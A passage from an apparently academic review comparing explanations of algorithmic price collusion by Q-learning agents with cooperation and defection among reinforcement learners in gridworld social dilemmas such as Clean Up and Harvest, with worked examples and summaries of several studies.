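Coins is hard for the first view to explain. It has only two players, so each agent knows who took its coin. An agent can retaliate by taking a coin of the other player's colour, which also earns it reward, and it can stop whenever it likes. Three of the four requirements are clearly met, yet selfish agents still reach only about a quarter of the gain from full cooperation. The most plausible explanation is that Coins fails the fourth. A coin vanishes when a player takes it, so an agent that acts only on its current view has no record of the theft, whereas a pricing agent sees its rival's last price every period. If that is the explanation, giving the agents in Coins a record of recent pickups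 should make them more cooperative.

In markets, this view predicts that prices should fall if the rival's price is hidden, if agents can't tell which firm cut its price, if retaliation is expensive, or if prices can't recover afterwards. If removing one of the four requirements left prices just as high, something other than punishment would have to be sustaining them. The memory test supports the prediction for Calvano and colleagues' agents. Sivachandran and Paleja come closer to removing punishment itself by subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it behaves differently after its rival defects than after its rival cooperates. Collusion falls substantially, whether firms set prices or quantities. But a second component of their method steers the agents towards the competitive equilibrium, so the drop can't all be attributed to the penalty.

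## Second view: prices stay high because agents stop testing lower ones

A Q-learning agent revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. If it earned little from a low price early in training because its rival was also pricing low, its estimate for that price stays low even after the rival raises its price and undercutting becomes profitable. On the second view, prices stay high because the agents have stopped trying these profitable price cuts, and no threat of punishment is needed to deter them.

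If this view is right, prices should stay high even where punishment is impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that prices stayed high in a simulated market where agents had no memory, so they could not respond to a price cut, and a discount factor of 0, so future retaliation could not affect their choices.

### Learning only from the price charged

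Two firms in this market sell the same product, and each has a cost of 2 per unit. All customers buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms share them equally if the prices match. Customers pay at most 10, so 10 is the monopoly price. Each firm chooses from 100 possible prices, and the one-shot Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13, just above cost. Each agent stores a single value per price. These values start between 10 and 20, higher than any profit the market allows, and these optimistic starting values replace random exploration.

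Asker and colleagues compared two ways of updating. In asynchronous updating, which the pricing agents in the previous sections use, the agent corrects only the value of the price it charged. In synchronous updating, it corrects the values of all prices. If it charged 7 and its rival charged 8, it also calculates what 6 or 9 would have earned against a rival at 8 and updates those values. This calculation requires the rival's price and the demand function.

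In all 100 runs, synchronous agents reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. Asynchronous agents took up to 4,600 periods to settle. Their median price was 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06.

Suppose both agents charge 8 and each earns 3. If one cut its price to 7.90, it would win all the customers and earn 5.90. A synchronous agent computes this every period, so its value for 7.90 rises until it cuts its price. An asynchronous agent doesn't compute this, so if its value for 7.90 is 2.5, left over from a time when its rival was cheaper, that value stays at 2.5. Both agents keep charging 8 as long as 8 has the highest value in each agent's table and no other price has a value above 3. Asker and colleagues prove that asynchronous agents can settle this way at any price on the grid if their starting values vary enough. Synchronous agents with a discount factor of 0 can settle only at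 a Nash equilibrium.

Giving agents even a little knowledge of the market lowers prices a lot. Asker and colleagues let the asynchronous agents assume only that demand falls as price rises. An agent that sold nothing at 7 can then infer that it would have sold nothing at 8, and it lowers its value estimates for both prices. Prices ended between 2.03 and 3.84.

Random exploration did less to lower prices. In the most intensive version, agents explored for 10,000 periods, were choosing at random about 40 per cent of the time at the end, and had tried every price at least 48 times, but the median price was still 4.15. Adding competitors had a much stronger effect. Prices ended above the Nash level in every run with two firms, 71.5 per cent of runs with three, and about 12 per cent with five.

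Asker and colleagues also restored the agents' memory and patience, on a coarser grid of 25 prices. With asynchronous learning, the median price rose to 10, the full monopoly price. It was 8.75 when agents had memory but a discount factor of 0, and 8.34 when they had neither memory nor patience. So most of the increase over the competitive price occurred where punishment could play no part.

The synchronous agents are harder for the second view to explain. With memory and a discount factor of 0.95, their median price was 6.25, far above the highest Nash price on that grid, about 2.5. These agents can calculate exactly what a price cut would earn today, but their estimate of what it would earn later depends on the value they assign to a state they no longer visit. If that value is low, they avoid the cut, much as they would if a real punishment followed. Asker and colleagues point out that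 such agents can look as if they follow a trigger strategy, though the low value may come from their starting values or from a few random experiments.

### Two learners without memory

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, where players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose two agents without memory play this game with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0. Each agent keeps one value for cooperating and one for defecting. When a value is updated, the new value is 85 per cent of the old one plus 15 per cent of the payoff just received.

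Both agents start with a value of 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so both defect and earn 1. Over five rounds, the value of defecting falls to 2.70, 2.45, 2.23, 2.04 and then about 1.9. Neither agent has tried cooperating, so its value is still 2, and both switch to it in the same round. They then earn 3 each, and the value of cooperating climbs towards 3.

Once it is close to 3, one agent explores and defects. It earns 4, the highest payoff in the game, and its value of defecting becomes

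$$0.85 \times 1.9 + 0.15 \times 4 = 2.215$$

This value is well below 3, so the agent goes back to cooperating. Further exploratory defections against a cooperating partner raise it to 2.48, 2.71, 2.90 and 3.07, so it takes five in all before the agent values defecting more than cooperating. If an agent explores in one round out of 100 and half of its random moves are defections, that takes about 1,000 rounds on average. If exploration fades out sooner, both agents keep cooperating permanently, although each could earn more by defecting in any single round.

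The partner loses from each of these defections but can't retaliate, because it has no record of them. Its value of cooperating drops from 3 to 2.55, then returns to within 0.02 of 3 after twenty rounds of mutual cooperation.

The rounds after the fifth defection depend on how much the partner has explored. Suppose it has made four exploratory defections and so values defecting at 2.904. With no further exploration, the rounds go as follows.

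| Round | First agent | Second agent | First agent's values after the round (cooperate / defect) | Second agent's values after the round (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 3.000 / 3.208 | 2.550 / 2.904 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 3.000 / 2.877 | 2.550 / 2.618 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 2.550 / 2.877 | 2.550 / 2.825 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2.550 / 2.595 | 2.550 / 2.552 |
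| 5 | Defects | Defects | 2.550 / 2.356 | 2.550 / 2.319 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2.618 / 2.356 | 2.618 / 2.319 |

By round 6 they are cooperating again, and several more exploratory defections will have to happen before the next breakdown.

If instead the partner has never explored and still values defecting at 1.9, the two agents exploit each other in turn for about fifty rounds. Each time an agent cooperates alone, its value of cooperating falls, until that value is below 1 for both agents. Mutual defection gives a reward of 1, so both then keep defecting. In this example, cooperation recovers when the agents' estimates are close together and collapses when they are far apart.

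### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls this link between the two agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates are correlated because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. While both cooperate, each learns the value of cooperating with a cooperating partner. When one begins to defect regularly, the other soon follows, and each learns the value of defecting against a defector. Their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they update them almost every round, while their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they rarely cooperate during this phase. Each agent therefore compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection, and goes back to cooperating.

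In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players has two dollars and can cooperate by putting them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed. Mutual cooperation pays each player $2g$, defecting alone pays $2+g$, cooperating alone pays $g$, and mutual defection pays each player 2. Setting $g = 1.5$, then doubling each payoff and subtracting 3, gives the payoffs 3, 4, 0 and 1.

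Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners with no memory and a constant exploration rate of 0.1. The agents learned to defect only when $g$ was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, interrupted by irregular spells of defection. To explain the pattern, they approximate learning by a continuous process in which every update is tiny. If both agents start with the same estimates, the outcome depends on whether the exploration rate lies above or below

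$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

Above this threshold, the agents always end up defecting. Below it, some starting values still lead to permanent defection, but from others the agents can settle where the two actions have equal value, and there they cooperate at least half of the time. For $g = 1.5$ the threshold is about 0.42, and at an exploration rate of 0.1 the agents cooperate about 97 per cent of the time, according to the formula. For $g = 1.1$ the threshold is just under 0.1, which fits the simulations.

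The coupling disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such agents learn to avoid dominated actions, such as cooperation here, which give a lower payoff than some other action whatever the partner does. Agents that update synchronously meet the equal-speed condition, so the theorem offers a general explanation for what Asker and colleagues saw in their simulations.

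Whether this counts as cooperation without punishment depends partly on how punishment is defined. Conjeaud describes memoryless Q-learning as a reactive commitment to cooperate, because an agent that loses enough from its partner's defections starts to defect as well, so a long defection eventually hurts the defector. But the agent is reacting to its own falling payoff, and would react the same way to a drop in demand. In Conjeaud's simulations, an agent that explores more than its partner discovers sooner that defecting gives a higher payoff, and exploits its partner for a while.

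Conjeaud cites a theoretical result that points the other way. Dolgopolov proved that when agents choose random actions at a rate that shrinks towards zero, mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome, roughly the only one that remains likely in the very long run. Banchio and Mantegazza instead let the size of each update shrink towards zero. The worked example suggests why this difference matters. With large updates and rare exploration, one agent can easily get several experiments ahead of the other, and cooperation collapsed in the example when this happened. So coupling may keep prices high for a long time but not permanently.

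### When exploration ends too early

In the pricing duopoly exploration does end, and whatever the agents believe at that point becomes permanent. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses this for Q-learners that remember the last prices, as the agents of Calvano and colleagues do. The firms explore for a limited time and afterwards always charge the price with the highest Q-value. One theorem assumes that all Q-values start at zero. If every firm happens to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, that price ends up with a positive value while every lower price stays at zero. The firms then keep charging the high price, because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

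The theorem shows that this happens with positive probability, but the lower bound it gives can be very small. With 15 prices and two firms, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period is 1 in 225, and they have to keep picking it until exploration stops. The argument also works for any price that earns a profit, including the competitive one. It therefore explains why a high price persists once it is reached, but not why learners reach high prices so much more often than low ones. The worked example partly explains this. When both agents charge a low price, their estimate of its value falls until another price looks better.

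Chica and colleagues relate their result to two older ideas in economics, incomplete learning and self-confirming equilibrium. In 1974 Michael Rothschild showed that a seller that doesn't know its demand can settle on the wrong price even if it experiments optimally, because it learns about a price only by charging it. Self-confirming equilibrium, introduced by Fudenberg and Levine, is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs, which must be correct about what happens in play but can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Two sellers that both wrongly expect a price cut to fail, and therefore never cut, satisfy this definition.

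Abada and Lambin (2023) give a similar explanation for a different market, where a few learning agents operate batteries. The agents buy and sell a storable good and see only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reach decisions that look collusive. Abada and Lambin show that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and that a regulator can push the market towards better outcomes by intervening while the agents learn.

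If high prices come from a failure to learn, a better learner should be able to take advantage of them. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov find in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms do exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and conclude that progress in algorithms may sometimes reduce the problem. The first view suggests the opposite, since more capable agents should be better at learning to reward and punish.

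### An audit of the punishment evidence

None of this shows that the agents of Calvano and colleagues are making the same mistake. Those agents have memory, patience and a long period of random exploration, and the forced-deviation test seems to show that they really retaliate. To examine this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in their 2026 audit, froze the value tables of their 1,024 trained pairs so that no agent could keep learning, then ran a series of tests on the fixed strategies.

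The original result replicated. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 98 per cent of pairs both prices later returned to their earlier levels. When one agent was instead forced to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after a cut. A price rise harms the agent that makes it and benefits its rival, so deterring price cuts gives the rival no obvious reason to start a price war. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same market. The response doesn't rule out punishment, since a strict strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices, but it makes deterrence a less natural description.

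The audit also shows why prices return. Two frozen agents that see only the last pair of prices behave like a fixed map, in which each of the 225 price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. From any starting point, they must eventually reach an attractor, which is either a price pair that repeats or a cycle of price pairs. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 states lead to the same attractor, so prices must return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same property in their own sessions and took it as evidence that the agents know how to restart cooperation.

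The single attractor is weaker evidence against punishment than it may seem, because two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every state, and Pavlov punishes defection. But it does mean that the return to high prices can no longer count as a sign of punishment. Having only 225 states doesn't explain the single attractor. Pairs with random value tables had 3.4 attractors on average and returned to their earlier prices in only 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs, and they took nearly three times as long.

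In another test, each of the 2,048 agents played against a scripted grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. The test measures whether agents respond to a threat, so an agent could fail it and still punish others. But an agent that kept its price high because it expected retaliation for cuts should have done better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing strategies by hand and stored them in a table the same size as the agents'. Both worked, so the agents' memory was large enough for punishment.

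They then paired frozen agents with partners from other training runs, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired agents with learning switched on, the profit gain also collapsed, but it largely recovered over the next tens of thousands of periods. The result with frozen agents shows that this recovery comes from new learning, and that what the agents had already learned was almost useless with a new partner.

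Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion survived a change of partner when each agent remembered only its own last price. Collusion was therefore most robust in the setting where retaliation was hardest, since these agents couldn't observe a rival's price cut or punish it selectively.

### Which price cuts would pay?

The most direct test of deterrence is whether an agent could gain by departing from its strategy. For a single forced price cut, the audit's results match those of Calvano and colleagues. The cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. The agent gains about 0.035 in the period of the cut and loses about 0.208 in discounted profit while prices recover.

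But an agent can do more than cut its price once and then return to its learned strategy. If its partner's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem with 225 states, in which the partner's response to each price is known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved this problem exactly for every agent. On average, the best strategy earned 17.5 per cent more than the learned one. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents had already learned a best strategy, and both agents had done so in only one pair.

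That gain is larger than simple undercutting would bring. In the earlier example of a common price of 1.78, the best undercut raises profit from 0.323 to 0.355, so a firm that could undercut forever without any reaction would gain about 10 per cent. To average 17.5 per cent, many of the best strategies probably lead the partner into states where it charges even more than usual. The partner charges more there because those states rarely arose late in training, so its table holds little experience of them.

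Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that deviation is never tried, and they suggest that the trained pairs are in something like a self-confirming equilibrium. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer states, and their estimates for the others become outdated or rely on a handful of visits. This stabilizes the high prices and also removes the experience that could undermine them. They also found lower prices with a finer price grid.

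### How well the punishment account survives

The first view still has considerable support. The audit confirms that rivals respond to a cut and that a single cut is rarely profitable, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't deny that retaliation may help to stabilise prices against simple deviations. The direction of the response also needs explaining. A price of 1.78 is the tenth of 15 on the grid, so a rival that reacted at random would lower its price about 60 per cent of the time, but the rival lowers it in 99 per cent of pairs. The agents have evidently learned to price low when they are away from their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues report that, averaged over sessions, the learned strategies are almost flat and fairly competitive. Together, these results could mean that the agents price competitively by default and have found one profitable exception. They would then lose money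 by leaving that exception, whether or not any part of their strategy exists to deter deviations.

The two studies disagree more seriously about how close the agents are to optimal play. Calvano and colleagues count about half of their sessions as equilibria on the path of play, put the average shortfall at 0.2 per cent, and see very little scope for even a clever opponent to exploit the agents. In their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find only one pair in 1,024 in which neither agent could do better. They attribute the gap to the original procedure, which, as they read it, checks only one-step improvements, while theirs allows any sequence of prices. Computing both measures on the same trained pairs would settle the question.

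Training may account for part of the gap, because most of the audited agents trained for a fixed time rather than until their behaviour stopped changing. In the five pairs trained under the original rules, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent, but four of five agents still undercut the grim-trigger opponent. Five pairs are too few to tell how much of the remaining gap is real, and the audit covers only tabular Q-learning in one market with one discount factor.

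The finding that agents without memory set high prices is also open to dispute. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents priced almost competitively, while those of Asker and colleagues did not. The two studies used different markets and different exploration, and in their 2023 follow-up Calvano and colleagues attribute such spurious collusion to inadequate exploration. Their 2020 experiments support this claim, because agents given large constant initial values and no random exploration colluded almost perfectly. Even a nearly perfect profit gain can therefore be a sign of poor learning.

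On current evidence, retaliation makes the simplest price cut unprofitable in most pairs of agents, but it doesn't make the high price optimal, and the agents would abandon that price if they knew more.

### Gridworld defection as successful learning

The second view reverses the usual reading of the contrast with gridworlds, where selfish agents may defect because they do find the profitable deviation. In Coins, the deviation is a single step onto a coin of the other player's colour, which gives an immediate reward. In Commons Harvest, it is eating an apple that should have been left so the patch could regrow. An agent can discover either deviation without planning, and it does so repeatedly because gridworld training keeps some randomness in its actions to the end. A pricing agent also earns more immediately when it tries a single price cut, but its best deviation against a trained partner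 may pass through several states it has rarely visited.

If this view is right, pricing agents should behave more like gridworld agents when something keeps their knowledge of other prices up to date. Asker and colleagues found this with impatient agents that updated synchronously, and Banchio and Mantegazza's exploration threshold is also consistent with it. With patient agents, synchronous updating lowered prices but did not make them competitive, so for them the prediction holds only in part. The view also implies that gridworld agents whose exploration fades while they happen to be cooperating should keep cooperating.

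It is less clear that gridworld agents have finished learning. In Clean Up, selfish agents end with a return of zero, so even a purely selfish agent may well have been able to earn more by acting differently. We could test this with the audit's method, by freezing six trained agents and training the seventh against them for much longer. If the seventh can't improve, the group's defection is a best response. If it can, agents in both literatures stopped learning too soon, and their results differ because they happened to stop at different policies.

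## Third view: cooperation in a gridworld is harder to discover and to enforce

A firm in the pricing duopoly cooperates by picking one high price from a menu of fifteen, whereas an agent in Clean Up has to leave the orchard, find the river, clean many tiles without earning anything, and return before the others have eaten the new apples. On the third view, this difference explains much of why agents collude in pricing games but defect in gridworlds. Trial and error rarely produces such a long sequence of useful actions, and an agent that does produce it has few good ways to make the others do their share.

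Leibo and colleagues argue that in a sequential social dilemma, an agent learns whether to cooperate while it is still learning how to, and that cooperating may be much easier or much harder to carry out than defecting. Changing the four payoffs of a matrix game cannot represent that difference in difficulty. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and an agent can often see what its partner is starting to do and adjust.

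### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues check whether a game is a sequential social dilemma by matching trained policies against each other. In Gathering, where two players collect apples and can fire beams at each other, a policy that fires often counts as defecting and one that rarely fires counts as cooperating.

1. Train pairs of independent learners under conditions that lead to different behaviour. Pairs that grew up with plentiful apples and short removals supply the cooperators, and pairs that grew up with scarce apples and long removals supply the defectors.
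2. Choose a version of the game to study, and draw one cooperator and one defector for each player.
3. Let them play an episode in each combination. Two cooperators give $R$, two defectors give $P$, and a mixed pair gives $T$ to the defector and $S$ to the cooperator.
4. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which shows what each player would earn if both committed to a policy before the game began. The matrix depends on which policies go into it, and this is a problem when comparing gridworlds with markets.

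### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, an apple reappears a fixed number of frames after a player takes it, and a player hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a fixed time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied the reappearance and removal times and trained agents for 40 million steps in each condition. Agents that faced scarce apples or long removals became aggressive early in training, and any later change in the firing rate was nearly always an increase.

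Most of the versions that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent has a motive of greed, because removing its rival leaves it all the apples, and a motive of fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone in the orchard. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are within the radius. When the group reward was raised or the radius widened, both wolves were present at more of the captures. They learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

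So independent learners sometimes cooperate in gridworlds, but these results don't show them cooperating when they could gain by defecting. When apples regrow faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, and when the group reward is large enough, a wolf does better by hunting with its partner. The pricing agents, by contrast, keep their prices high even though each could raise its profit that period by undercutting.

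In two further experiments, which bear more directly on the third view, Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks. The agents then defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The paper attributes this to how difficult each behaviour is. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam is difficult, while collecting apples requires almost no attention to the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is difficult and hunting alone is simple. So cooperation was harder to learn than defection in Wolfpack but easier in Gathering, and the third view can't be right that it is always harder.

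They also varied how much the agents valued the future, and in both games more patient agents defected more readily. In Gathering this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when no one competes for the apples. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' agents in the pricing duopoly earned more as their discount factor rose. Patience helps cooperation if agents expect retaliation, but these gridworld agents show no sign of expecting it.

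### Fear and greed with many players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. For example, seven agents with two policies each have 128 possible combinations. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is based on how many agents cooperate, regardless of which ones.

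Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average returns of a cooperator and a defector when $\ell$ players cooperate. An agent whose co-players include $\ell$ cooperators earns $R_c(\ell+1)$ if it cooperates and $R_d(\ell)$ if it defects. The diagram plots these two returns against $\ell$. Greed means that defecting gives a higher return when many others cooperate, and fear means that the same holds when few cooperate. Greed alone makes a game like Chicken, fear alone makes it like Stag Hunt, and both together make it a Prisoner's Dilemma (*Fairness over Equality*, 2026).

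Guo and colleagues find greed in their version of Clean Up. Apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents cooperate by cleaning, and cleaning itself earns nothing. Once enough others clean, an agent does better by staying in the orchard.

To illustrate such a threshold, suppose a cooperator splits its time between the river and the orchard, so it picks apples half as fast as a defector. No apples grow with fewer than three cooperators, and with three or more the orchard yields 100 apples per cooperator.

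| Co-players who cooperate | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 55 |
| 4 | 56 | 80 |
| 5 | 75 | 111 |
| 6 | 100 | 150 |

If nobody cleans, no agent can gain by starting to clean alone, so universal defection is a Nash equilibrium. Another equilibrium has exactly three cleaners and four free-riders. A cleaner's payoff would fall from 27 to 0 if it stopped, and a free-rider's would fall from 55 to 40 if it started cleaning. Every agent earns more in this equilibrium than when nobody cleans, and agents don't need threats to sustain it.

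If the real game resembles this example, agents that get a return of zero in Clean Up do so partly because they failed to find a better equilibrium. Freezing six trained agents and training the seventh could miss this failure. The seventh might be unable to improve, which would make the group's behaviour a mutual best response, even though three agents could all gain by switching together.

The threshold depends on the rules. In a five-player variant of Clean Up in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a lone cooperator among defectors earns more than it would if everyone defected, because one cleaner is enough to make some apples grow. That game also has greed without fear, but universal defection is not an equilibrium between the two policies.

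### How much selfish agents can discover

Whether independent deep learners cooperate in Clean Up and Commons Harvest depends on what they have learned before they meet. The evidence comes from Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), who trained separate PPO agents, each on its own reward, and added players one at a time in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) states without qualification that independent deep learners fail to cooperate in these two games, which is too broad.

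Exploration was so difficult in Clean Up that Willis and colleagues capped the pollution while they tuned a single agent, so that any cleaning made apples grow. They then used that agent's policy as the starting point for the multi-player training. In a run recorded at the end of this training, three of the seven selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the growth. This is still free-riding compared with the group's best outcome, but it is far from nobody cleaning the river, and it looks a little like the equilibrium in the example.

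In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents sustained the orchard in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, performance collapsed. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting.

Another of their games is the clearest case of agents failing to discover cooperation. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when the others eat them too. Willis and colleagues found that each agent would do better by switching to green, yet PPO agents that started in the full group ate almost only red ones. Agents that started in smaller groups, where the eater's share of a green mushroom is larger, did learn to eat them.

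These agents defected because a profitable form of cooperation was hard to find, just as pricing agents, on the second view, collude because a profitable defection is hard to find. In both cases the learners got a lower payoff than they could have had.

But discovery can't be the whole explanation. Willis and colleagues also trained agents to master each game alone before placing them with six others. Without a change in rewards, these agents did not reach cooperative outcomes in either Clean Up or Harvest. In Harvest, agents hardly need to discover restraint. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve independent learners on an earlier version of the game. At first the agents wandered at random and the orchard stayed healthy. After about 900 episodes they had learned to harvest efficiently,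 and as a result they were soon collecting less than half as many apples as when they acted randomly.

### Enforcement with beams

In the third phase of the same experiment, the agents discovered that they could hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. As they used it more, fewer agents were harvesting at any time, and total returns climbed back slightly above their original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes this outcome as exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, which seems right. A pricing agent that punishes an undercutter, by contrast, ends up back at a high price with the same rival still in the market.

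Hughes and colleagues show that agents can police each other with the actions available. In their five-player version of Harvest, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. Selfish agents did not use fines to protect the orchard. The researchers then gave some agents an extra penalty for earning less than the others, a simple model of envy. One envious agent in five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much. But the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

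So the agents could enforce restraint, but selfish ones had too little reason to. The agent that fires gives up reward, while everyone shares the apples it saves. In the pricing duopoly, by contrast, matching a price cut pays for itself. In Clean Up, envy did not help even with the fining beam available, because a fine can teach an agent to stop doing something but doesn't direct it to the river.

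### Changing the incentives step by step

Guo and colleagues' reward-exchange experiments give the best evidence on whether the agents are capable of cooperating. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ players, so it learns from

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Each setting has a ratio, which is an agent's gain when one co-player earns a point divided by its gain when it earns a point itself. The ratio is 0 under individual reward and 1 under common reward. With seven players and a ratio of 0.25, an agent keeps 40 per cent of each point it earns and passes 10 per cent to each of the others. At 0.5 it keeps 25 per cent and passes 12.5 per cent to each.

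| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

Clean Up goes from zero to 1,260 at the first step up in the ratio. The game, network and learning algorithm are the same at every ratio, so the networks can represent a cleaning policy and PPO can find one. This counts against any version of the third view in which cooperation in Clean Up is too complicated for these agents. In Harvest, however, a ratio of 0.25 has almost no effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder when no walls divide the orchard.

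Returns in Clean Up fall again above 0.5. A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and it lets the agent benefit from other agents' work without contributing. The peak is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 340 across runs. But Willis and colleagues gradually lowered self-interest in their own version of Clean Up and also found the best results when agents kept about a quarter of their reward.

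The experiment doesn't show whether selfish agents could find conditional cooperation, in which an agent cleans as long as others do and stops when they stop, because reward exchange removes the need for it. Suppose an agent cleans all day and picks nothing, while each of its six co-players picks 100 apples. At a ratio of 0.25, it receives 60. It is rewarded for cleaning whether or not the others ever clean, so it has no reason to watch them or threaten them. After reward exchange, Willis and colleagues saw an agent like this, which cleaned full-time and harvested no apples.

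Reward exchange makes cleaning more worthwhile and also makes its benefit easier to notice, because a cleaner receives reward whenever any agent eats an apple. With individual reward, a cleaner gets nothing until it walks back and picks an apple itself. The jump from 0 to 1,260 could come from better incentives, easier discovery or both. To separate them, one could train agents with reward exchange until they clean, then slowly return them to individual reward and check whether some cleaning survives.

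*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes how Lerer and Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to gridworld games. Their agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then switches between them according to how its partner behaves. Conditional cooperation is therefore feasible in these games, but the designers built in the reciprocity, which an independent learner would have to discover.

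### Two benchmarks that don't match

Economists compare pricing agents' behavior with a computed Nash equilibrium, which the gridworld researchers don't have. For their Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues use agents trained on individual reward as defectors and agents trained on common reward as cooperators.

Under that method, selfish agents count as defectors whatever they do. In the pricing duopoly, the agents that charge about 1.78 would serve as the example of defection, so their profit gain of 0.85 would become 0 by construction and the results would no longer show collusion.

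The usual gridworld comparison, selfish return against common-reward return, is misleading in the other direction. Two firms that charge the Nash price earn about 66 per cent of their joint-monopoly profit, so a reader who saw only that percentage might think them fairly cooperative. Selfish agents in Coop Mining earn 61 per cent of the common-reward return and mine 57 per cent as much gold, which takes at least two players to mine. That looks like a shortfall in a table of gridworld results, but a profit gain of 0.57 in a pricing study would count as substantial collusion.

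In Coop Mining, gold gives each participant a reward of 8 and iron gives 1, so selfish agents may mine gold together simply because the reward is higher. Without an equilibrium for comparison, the 57 per cent could reflect either partial cooperation or ordinary self-interest.

The policies chosen as defectors can change which kind of dilemma a game appears to be. Guo and colleagues find that an agent in Harvest does better to cooperate if all the others do, so the game has fear but no greed. Willis and colleagues find that an agent in Harvest does better to defect however many others defect. In Clean Up, their defectors also clean the river, but later than the cooperators do. Hughes and colleagues created defectors by taking away some agents' ability to clean, and *OpenSocialJax* used prompts to assign language models to one role or the other. These versions of the games also differ in other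 ways, so the choice of policies may not explain all of the disagreement.

Coins is a clearer example. Guo and colleagues again report fear without greed. Yet a player gets 1 point for taking any coin and is never penalised for taking one, so against a partner that sticks to its own colour, it should earn more by taking both colours. They also classify Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires greed. Perhaps their defectors play poorly against a cooperator because they trained only with other defectors. If so, the diagram describes those particular policies better than the game.

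According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), empirical Schelling diagrams can help identify Nash equilibria. But they can only reveal equilibria among the policies they include. If the pricing duopoly is reduced to one high and one low price, it becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma whose only equilibrium is for both firms to charge the low price. A table of two fixed prices therefore leaves out every collusive equilibrium of the repeated game. A Schelling diagram of Harvest with two trained policies could similarly miss a conditional strategy.

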